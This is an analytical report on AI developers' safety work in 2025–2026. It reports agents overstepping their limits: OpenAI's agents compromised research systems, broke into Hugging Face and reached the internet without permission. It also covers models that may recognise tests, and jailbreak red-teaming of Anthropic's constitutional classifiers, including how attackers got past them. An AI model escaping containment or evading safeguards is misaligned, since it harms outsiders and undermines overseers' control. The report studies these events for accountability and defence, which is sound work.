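In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests more efficient. Automation can speed up standard tests, which a computer can repeat overnight. It is less likely to help find faults that nobody has thought to test for, since people need time to notice something odd and investigate it. Developers don't routinely publish how long testers had with each model, so outsiders can't tell whether the trend continued.

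The delays of 2026 are better documented. On July 20, after finding that its agents had compromised its research systems and broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research whenever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not quantify either. It later said it had restarted the large run on August 28.

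In late September, after agents had again reached the internet without permission, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. A spokesperson said training would resume only when the company was confident in its additional safeguards. That same week, the company withheld its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did badly in safety evaluations. But by December AISI had tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI had a successor ready within about two months.

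The lengths of these pauses can't be added together. In August, the two-week pause coincided with the hold on the large run and with the move to more secure environments. In September, the training pause and the withheld release affected different stages of development, but a company that won't release one model soon loses less by interrupting work on the next.

Anthropic acted later. In August it saw no need to pause, as Constantin reported. Its prospectus, filed publicly on October 26, disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. On November 30 Amodei announced that the next model would start pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, in January instead of November. The prospectus and the announcement may describe the same delay. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026),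 the announced delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if safety progress is unsatisfactory in January.

Six weeks is a substantial delay by Amodei's reckoning, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay postpones about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then. Testers given a fixed period also have to examine about twice as much change between one model and the next.

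Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day the delay was announced. Other news may have affected the price, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but it is some evidence against the idea that a company's share price will always fall immediately if it slows down. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company makes such sacrifices sometimes, but not always.

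Some measures will outlast the pauses. Monitoring and stronger isolation continue to use computing power and make work less convenient, and Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It will also experiment with a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model more capable than any before. During that period, nobody may use the model for research into more capable AI, but safety researchers can start working with it as soon as the company clears it for internal use, which gives them a short head start. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

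OpenAI's new rules also give safety staff more authority. When the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If these teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, the company expects them to stop the activity. This rule addresses the weakness Barkett and colleagues identified, where people raise an alarm but have no power to act on it. Its value depends on whether the teams stop an expensive training run when they are unsure, and OpenAI's announcement contains no record of how often that has happened.

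### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

No comparable figures seem to be public for these companies, though Google DeepMind has published one of the most detailed plans for technical safety. Meta has reported security breaches involving its agents, according to Ruwitch, but not what it devotes to preventing them. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the two companies' speed, but speed doesn't measure either one's safety work.

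xAI belongs to SpaceX, whose own prospectus gives an indirect comparison. SpaceX devoted about 38 of 277 pages to risks and Anthropic about 80 of 261, by the count of Wang and Soni. SpaceX also builds rockets and satellites, so only some of its pages can concern AI. More importantly, describing a risk costs very little compared with reducing it.

Independent ratings cover more companies but don't directly measure the resources those companies devote to safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. A company could score well with a careful policy but too few people to carry it out. Counts of published safety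 papers are also an imperfect measure of effort, because companies choose what to publish. The share of a company's papers that are about safety can fall because it has started writing more about its products, even if its safety teams have grown.

### Increases that follow accidents

Most of the increases at OpenAI came after something had gone wrong. The company extended its monitoring and isolated its research systems after the Hugging Face break-in, and it paused training in September after another escape. In an essay for The Atlantic, David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, called the company's approach reactive. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports his view that fixing problems only once they appear guarantees failures.

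There are exceptions. OpenAI imposed the August restrictions on Astra because of a test result, before anyone had reported harm from that model. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, though the delay followed months of incidents across the industry, including some at Anthropic.

The speed of OpenAI's response suggests that it could have put more protection in place earlier. Before July, it monitored internal use of its most advanced models and the training runs it considered riskiest, but not all training and testing in which models used tools. Within weeks of the break-in, it made monitoring compulsory for much more of this work, at an overhead of roughly 20 percent, so it probably already had most of the technique and chips it needed. Competition may explain why OpenAI hadn't used them more widely, or the company may have misjudged which work was dangerous.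 The resource figures don't show which explanation is right.

They also don't show how many accidents a given amount of safety work prevents. In August, Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions made by the company's agents, or at least 21,000. Some of the blocked actions might have caused serious harm, while others were probably harmless and only looked suspicious. To estimate the benefit, researchers would need to work out what would have happened without the monitor for a sample of blocked actions.

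A simple comparison between companies could even make safety spending appear to cause accidents. If developers spend more on safety after accidents, those with the worst records may have the largest safety budgets. Researchers could reduce this problem, as Rose did for airlines, by using figures from the year before the accidents. This would require companies to publish the same measures regularly for several years, as Anthropic says it intends to do.

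Someone outside the companies would also have to check the figures. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. So far they have given less access than that, according to Mowshowitz, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets.

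## What protection against misuse does and costs

Anthropic has published more exact figures for its misuse classifiers than any company has for accident prevention. It has measured how much computing power the classifiers use, how many ordinary requests they refuse, and how often paid attackers get past them. But classifiers are only one of several safeguards against misuse, and far fewer figures are available for the others.

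### How a dangerous request meets each safeguard

Suppose someone wants a chatbot's help making a chemical weapon. The developer can stop this person at several points, starting with the account. It can ask for a payment method or proof of identity, close accounts after abuse, and refuse certain customers. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic turned away firms under Chinese control. Account checks deter people who don't want to leave a trace, but they do little against a first offender. They also shut out honest people who lack the required documents or live in an excluded country.

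If the person gets an account, the request reaches a model that its developer has trained to refuse. This training catches blunt requests and adds almost nothing to running costs, since the model has to produce some answer anyway. It is much weaker against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a model without further protection refused only 14 percent of the jailbreaks tried on it. Training a model to refuse more would also make it refuse more harmless requests, such as questions from a pupil's chemistry homework.

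Classifiers check the request and the answer separately from the model. Adding them made the system refuse more than 95 percent of the same kind of attempts, so they stopped roughly 94 percent of those the model alone had let through. A patient attacker could still get through. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, 20 attempts would give a 64 percent chance of at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and a single answer is seldom enough to make a weapon. Sharma and colleagues therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a subject.

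Repeated attempts leave a record. By reviewing usage across many conversations, the developer's staff and automated systems can find a persistent attacker or a project that no single request reveals. By then, the person may already have received some help. According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that people had used its Claude models for weapons development, cyber operations, surveillance and fraud.

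Reviewers also have to separate a few criminals from many innocent customers. Suppose one request in a million is dangerous and a classifier flags 0.05 percent of all requests, or 500 in every million. At most one of those 500 is dangerous, so a developer that closed every flagged account would shut out hundreds of innocent customers for each criminal it caught.

Some requests are dangerous from one person and useful from another. A security engineer may need to know how an attacker could get into her employer's network so that she can secure it. An AI developer can check who she is and then give her a version of the model with looser filters. This spares approved users many wrong refusals, but anyone who steals an approved account gets the looser filters too. Small organisations may also find it hard to apply for approval, even when they need the help most.

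### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

To build a constitutional classifier, researchers write a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and restricted subjects. For example, the rules permit explaining the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many sample requests and answers for each rule. Other programs translate and rephrase the samples and add known types of jailbreak, and the researchers train the classifier on the results. When a new danger appears, they can quickly change the rules and generate new samples.

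The original system had one classifier for the request and another for the answer. The second scored the answer as the model produced it and could stop it before it was finished.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, though the attackers did extract some harmful information.

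That early version, which people tested at length, refused far too many ordinary requests to be used commercially. The 95 percent result comes from a later version, which Sharma and colleagues tested with automated attacks. It raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by a tolerable 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), all at Anthropic, report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that people attacking a practical version of the original design found four universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours each. The researchers responded with a classifier that checks each answer together with the request that produced it. This made disguised exchanges easier to recognise but used 50% more computing power.

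They then reduced the compute needed by running a light check on all traffic and sending only the suspicious part to a classifier that uses more compute. In the final version, the light check is a "probe", a simple formula applied to numbers that the model already computes while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no compute, and it passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier.

The table gives the results. A serious weakness is an attack that got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

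| Version | Computing power used (original design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer checked together | 150 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check, then expensive check | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then expensive check | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 percent is a share of the compute the older classifiers used, not of the compute needed to run the model. If the older classifiers added about 24 percent to the model's compute, as in the 2025 paper, the new ones would add less than 1 percent. This is a rough estimate, because the two papers used different models.

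In January 2026, Amodei gave a higher figure, writing that in some models the classifiers were "close to 5 percent of total inference costs" (the costs of running a model for its users), according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026). He may have meant an earlier version, since Anthropic had only just finished a month's trial of the new version on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. Both figures come from Anthropic.

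The results support the claim that the new classifiers use far less computing power and are no easier to defeat, but only weakly support the claim that they are harder to defeat. Attackers found one serious weakness in the final version in about 198,000 attempts. If it had been as weak as the version before it, they would still have found one or none almost half the time. If it had been as weak as the original design, they would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards between tests, which makes the results harder to compare.

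The improvement in refusals is also smaller than a comparison of the two papers suggests. The 2025 paper's figure was 0.38 points and the final version's was 0.05 percent, but Cunningham and colleagues' own copy of the original design refused only 0.073 percent of requests. The final version refused more than the two versions before it.

Some of the blocked requests were presumably dangerous, and refusing those was correct. The mistaken refusals probably affect a small group of people. The probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so a toxicologist could be refused every week while most customers never are.

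Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two separate checks, though this took considerable effort and automated tools. Nobody found one for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. British and US government testers also attacked various versions, but the rates in the table come from Anthropic's own programme, in which the company chose the questions and decided what counted as success.

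Bypassing a safeguard can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues used two methods to bypass the older classifiers on Claude Opus 4. The model's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one method and to 32.3 percent with the other. The difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that degrade the answers less.

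These tests cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks are arguably harder to filter, because someone who wants to exploit a flaw in a program may ask the same question as someone who wants to repair it. The tests also don't measure how many real attacks the classifiers prevent, which would require knowing what blocked users would otherwise have done.

### Releases that depend on misuse protection

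Safeguards now affect what companies release, when and to whom. Anthropic sells the same model under two names, Fable and Mythos, with different safeguards. A developer with only one version has to choose between filters that obstruct legitimate experts and filters too loose for the public. Offering two versions avoids that choice if the developer can tell experts from impostors. According to Constantin, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months for safety reasons.

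OpenAI restricts the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra but gives approved defenders more access through a service called Daybreak. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue uses OpenAI's main models for common defensive tasks, while Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive work. By September, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, including security companies, defence organisations and police forces.

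OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. The offer covers water systems, the electric grid, local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source projects, starting in the United States. OpenAI wants recipients to use the money within six months.

The $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, as Help Net Security points out, so it probably costs the company less than that. Anthropic's gross margin in 2025 was reportedly 40 percent, so a dollar of sales cost it about 60 cents to provide. At that margin, $1 billion of credit would cost OpenAI about $600 million. The cost would be lower still if OpenAI had spare chips, and some recipients may become paying customers.

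Daybreak isn't only misuse protection either. A utility that repairs a flaw in its software is safer from criminals and from an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. This spending counts as both misuse protection and accident prevention by the two tests used earlier to sort safety measures.

Anthropic has gone further and withheld some new models from general release. In a November 30 essay quoted in Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", which had not reached the standard that more capable models require.

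This pause is separate from the six-week delay in training the next model, although the opening of Johnson's article treats them as one. According to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic delayed training mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment. The release pause keeps finished models from customers because of possible misuse. It didn't stop all launches, since Anthropic had updated both Mythos and Fable in recent months, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

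Amodei called such delays costly but gave no figure in that passage, and he didn't say how good the classifiers would have to become. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the company keeps to its standard when a competitor releases something better. Still, a weak classifier has delayed a launch at Anthropic, which is evidence against the conjecture that misuse protection uses computing power and frustrates customers but takes developers little time.

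### Open-weight models and the time that safeguards buy

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a developer's safeguards determine whether people can misuse its AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. This is true of models that a company runs on its own computers. But people who download a model can change it, and some have published versions of open-weight models that no longer refuse dangerous requests.

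In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, explains that removing a model's refusals lets it answer questions it would otherwise have declined but doesn't make it more capable. Perhaps nobody has tested those answers for accuracy. Supporters of open models say versions altered this way help security researchers understand how AI behaves. Flick finds this plausible but not a convincing reason to publish them.

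Tom's Hardware also cites a September 2026 Mozilla report that estimated open-weight models trailed the leading closed American models by just over four months. If the estimate holds for dangerous abilities, the safeguards on a new closed model keep those abilities from a determined criminal for only about four months, after which he can switch to an open-weight model. A company that holds a model back for four months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, delays its release by about the length of that gap.

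The gap for a particular danger could be longer or shorter than the average. An open-weight model might match a closed one at writing ordinary software but not at planning a long attack on a network, and its developer may have left dangerous biology out of its training data. Large models also need expensive computers, although a criminal can rent them. According to the Associated Press, Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. His figure is an upper limit and includes Chinese models that nobody can download, so it doesn't contradict Mozilla's.

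American companies have a commercial interest in this argument, because cheap open-weight models take customers from them. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the companies have both real safety concerns and "commercial anxiety". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe warned against letting them form a "safety cartel". Their motives are a good reason to look for independent estimates of the gap, but they don't change the technical point, since anyone can download an altered model and see that it answers.

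A few months can be valuable if approved defenders use them to find and repair flaws with a powerful model before attackers have an equally powerful one without safeguards. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* that OpenAI is subsidising Daybreak to help defenders add its models to their existing security systems. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against malicious uses of AI.

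OpenAI set a small precedent after attacks on American water systems, when it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access to Daybreak and technical help. According to Help Net Security, the teams found flaws, wrote repairs and confirmed they worked while the water kept running. This shows the approach is practical, but nobody has reported how many attacks it prevented.

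OpenAI announced the $1 billion on September 3, the day it began to release Astra, and wants defenders to use it within six months, by early March. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models could match Astra in early January, two months before that deadline, so defenders who start late would be repairing their systems after attackers had a comparable model. A repair also protects nobody until it is installed, and a small utility with old equipment may take much longer to install one than to find the flaw.

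The argument is weaker for biological weapons. Programmers can repair some software flaws in days, but immunizing people against a new virus takes longer. Amodei has called for governments to invest in faster vaccine development and better protective equipment, projects that may take years. A four-month delay leaves little time for them, though it still postpones the danger with each new generation of models.

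### Whether the spending can be compared

The published figures can't show whether companies spend more on misuse protection or on accident prevention. Anthropic, for example, reported spending $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in early 2026. Suppose half of that went to running models for customers and half to research. If classifiers took 5 percent of the customer half, they cost about $220 million. If safety work took 6 percent of the research half, the share Anthropic reported for one week in July, it cost about $270 million.

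The two similar-looking sums rest on a guess about how the money was split. The 5 percent applied only to some models, and the newer classifiers should cost much less. The 6 percent may include research on misuse as well as accidents. OpenAI's 20 percent overhead for monitoring its agents can't supply the missing figures, because it is a percentage of a different company's spending on different work.

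Staff numbers are also hard to divide between preventing accidents and preventing misuse, because Anthropic gave a single figure for the people it moved to safety projects. Some of the work serves both purposes, so it can't be assigned to just one. For example, Anthropic fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

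Protection against misuse may cost developers more in lost revenue than in direct spending. A developer earns nothing from a model it withholds, and customers may switch to a competitor if a model wrongly refuses too many of their requests. If a launch would have brought in $100 million in its first month, a one-month delay could cost more than running the classifiers, even if some of the sales came later.

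To compare efforts to prevent accidents with efforts to prevent misuse, companies would have to report the computing power and staff time used for each as shares of the same total, with a separate line for measures that serve both. They would also have to give the length of each delay and its cause, estimate lost sales, and value free credits at what they cost to provide. The reports should cover results as well as spending, including how many harmless requests the safeguards refused and how often outside attackers got past them.

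Someone outside an AI company would need to check its risk reports. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei admitting that Anthropic's safety documents run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk reports, but doubts that anyone can specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game.

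Common measures would make gaming harder. Anthropic has been working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*. The scale would let outsiders compare how well different companies' safeguards resist jailbreaks. They would still need a common way to count what each company spends on safeguards.

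## Safety policies and laws, and how they weigh the two risks

Companies' promises are easier to compare than their spending, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a frontier safety policy, a set of rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. These policies are more specific about safeguards against misuse than about safeguards against accidents. But their most exact thresholds concern automated AI research, even though a chemical weapon is easier to define than a loss of control. Their requirements to stop work are also no more specific for misuse than for accidents.

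### Thresholds and safeguards

The table shows where each company has set a threshold. It uses the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds | "High" and "Critical" levels | Critical level, under misuse |
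| Cyberattacks | None | "High" and "Critical" levels | Critical level, under misuse |
| Loss of control | One threshold | No level of its own | Critical levels for misalignment |
| Automated AI research | One threshold, partly numerical | "High" and "Critical" levels | Critical levels |

A model crosses Anthropic's lower weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new weapon as destructive as COVID-19. What counts as significant help is open to judgement, but Anthropic promises specific safeguards: classifiers at least as robust as its first constitutional classifiers, access controls for trusted users, rewards for people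 who find jailbreaks, and security for the model's weights.

The company also set itself a goal for preventing misuse that it could have visibly missed. By January 2027, it wanted to have an internal method for finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers that worked at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, by its own assessment.

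Anthropic's rules on loss of control are looser. They cover systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that are capable enough of autonomy and deception for their sabotage to make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic plans to describe these systems' behaviour, the monitoring and the remaining risk in a Risk Report every three to six months, but it sets no minimum standard for the monitoring. If its practices change, it must report noteworthy changes and should make "a strong attempt" to keep the risk from rising significantly.

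Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more exact than anything in its rules on weapons. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If a normal year brought three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, for a ninefold gain, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain.

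This threshold has been hard to apply despite its numbers. Anthropic revised the wording in April and again in July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. A document it had issued the day before said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the document is about a single model and the statement to investors is about where the company's research is heading.

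Outsiders can't easily check either statement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

Cyberattacks are a second exception to the idea that misuse rules are more specific. Anthropic has no threshold for them, although its Mythos model found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

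For each category in the table for which OpenAI has levels, it doesn't release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. The definition for AI research is again the most quantitative. One sign of the Critical level there is that AI produces a new generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months.

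A threshold written with attackers in mind can also help prevent accidents. In August 2026, OpenAI required secure research environments for Astra because of its cyber abilities, and these environments also protect outsiders from the company's own agents.

Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, reports that the company merged its rules on misalignment and AI research. It describes the update as an improvement overall, but the new governance section as thin and the framework as still dependent on the company's internal judgement. According to a summary in ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal body must approve a documented argument for safety before any broad release. That rule covers both accidents and misuse after release, but an accident can also happen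 earlier, during training.

These policies and laws don't specify exactly which test result should trigger a safeguard. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and this applies to weapons as much as to misalignment.

### When a company has to stop

Early policies were firmer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older comparison, found that the policies it examined set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its policy replaced that promise with duties that depend on competitors.

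Anthropic now has to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, it must wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models have contained the risk, it must wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

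Both duties apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model that crossed only a weapons threshold would trigger neither duty, even if its classifiers were weak. The only part of the policy that can force a delay therefore depends on the AI research threshold, although the case for safety Anthropic must then make also covers misuse.

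The larger gap is that nothing obliges Anthropic to delay if a careless rival is close behind, even though the two-team model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts the most danger when the race is close. The race may already be close. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Logan Kilpatrick, a Google employee, said in September that his company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors. If rivals have reached that stage, Anthropic would struggle to show that it was clearly ahead.

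In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and by November it had delayed training its next model, though no rule required it to. The delay is evidence that a company may be cautious even without a duty to be. But employees, customers and rivals can't rely on that caution, because the company may choose differently next time.

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic make the final decision in most cases. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if they justify going ahead mainly by pointing to the dangers that other companies' models already pose.

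### The companies' reasons and the critics' replies

Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company also cited the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal rules.

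Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*: some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. The company's earlier experience with test schedules makes this believable. It once required a full round of evaluations every three months and finished one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months because the schedule had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. The three-month rule was a burden, but because it was precise, everyone could see that the company had broken it.

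In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change openly. But he objects that because people had relied on the old promises, breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another's commitments in future. In a second post, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change the text whenever it likes.

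GovAI's first reaction was also rather negative, but its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* makes clear that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard. Anthropic changed only the status of future safeguards. For example, strong protection against well-resourced attackers trying to steal model weights became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised a significant effort to match any better safeguard a rival adopted, if it could do so at similar cost.

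Like the copying in the laboratory race, this promise could spread precautions that rivals can see. But it applies only when matching the rival is affordable, so an expensive precaution may not spread.

Amodei believes competition can also raise safety standards. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says rivals soon become more interested in that practice. The companies' policies are better evidence than his own account, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published one in 2023. But Anthropic's influence has limits, as it showed by dropping the strictest part of its own framework within three years.

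*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

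This clause is firm evidence only of OpenAI's position in April 2025, and it may have changed since. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, but did not confirm each clause. By August the company was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

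Careless rivals are a better reason to relax misuse protection than to relax accident prevention. If criminals can switch to a rival's model, OpenAI's filters prevent less harm. But a rival's poor containment doesn't make OpenAI's own agents less likely to break out, and a company that relaxed its containment in response would add its own accidents to the rival's. Anthropic's concern about falling behind and losing influence, however, applies to both kinds of protection.

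### Safety cases before release

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. These usually concern a system about to go into service, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should also be able to justify training a model.

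OpenAI took up safety cases for training in September and November 2026. A safety case for training puts accidents before misuse, because a model in training has no customers. Nobody outside the company can ask it for a weapon, so it doesn't need a customer filter yet. The developer has to argue that the model can't escape its environment or tamper with its monitors. The case also has to cover security, because a thief could steal the weights or an employee could abuse his access and misuse the model.

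Rules that apply during development can cover risks that release rules miss. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a rule that took effect only at release could not have prevented that. The Critical level in OpenAI's 2025 framework already required safeguards during development, but only for a model that had become exceptionally capable. A safety case for each major training run could come earlier, before anyone knew exactly what the finished model could do.

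Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of such an argument. Its part on misalignment makes eight main claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, that known misalignment will do little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Other claims cover what would happen if the company was wrong about this, including whether its monitoring would catch the model in time. The report is far more detailed than the policy's short clause on loss of control, so comparing only the policy texts would understate how much work Anthropic puts into the subject.

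But the detail doesn't make the conclusion measurable. One claim is that catastrophic harm from hidden misalignment is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated", and two readers could accept that and still disagree about whether to proceed. Anthropic also says its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken its evidence, as it may have weakened AISI's. Developers of classifiers have a similar problem with unknown jailbreaks, but they can at least pay people to look for them.

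### What the law requires

Most of the rules described so far are voluntary. The binding laws weigh accidents and misuse more evenly than the company policies do, mainly because the laws require developers to assess and disclose risks but seldom prescribe particular safeguards.

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must evaluate their models, test them against attacks, maintain cybersecurity and report serious incidents, as Tom's Hardware summarises. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice, which lists loss of control as a risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. A developer that follows the code must therefore work on preventing loss of control as well as misuse.

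California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The cause can be a model that gives expert help with a weapon, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. They must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

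New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on published safety plans, but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. A fast report helps other companies protect themselves after an accident or an attack. But reporting doesn't give a regulator the power to shut down an unsafe operation, which Hausman considered essential to nuclear safety.

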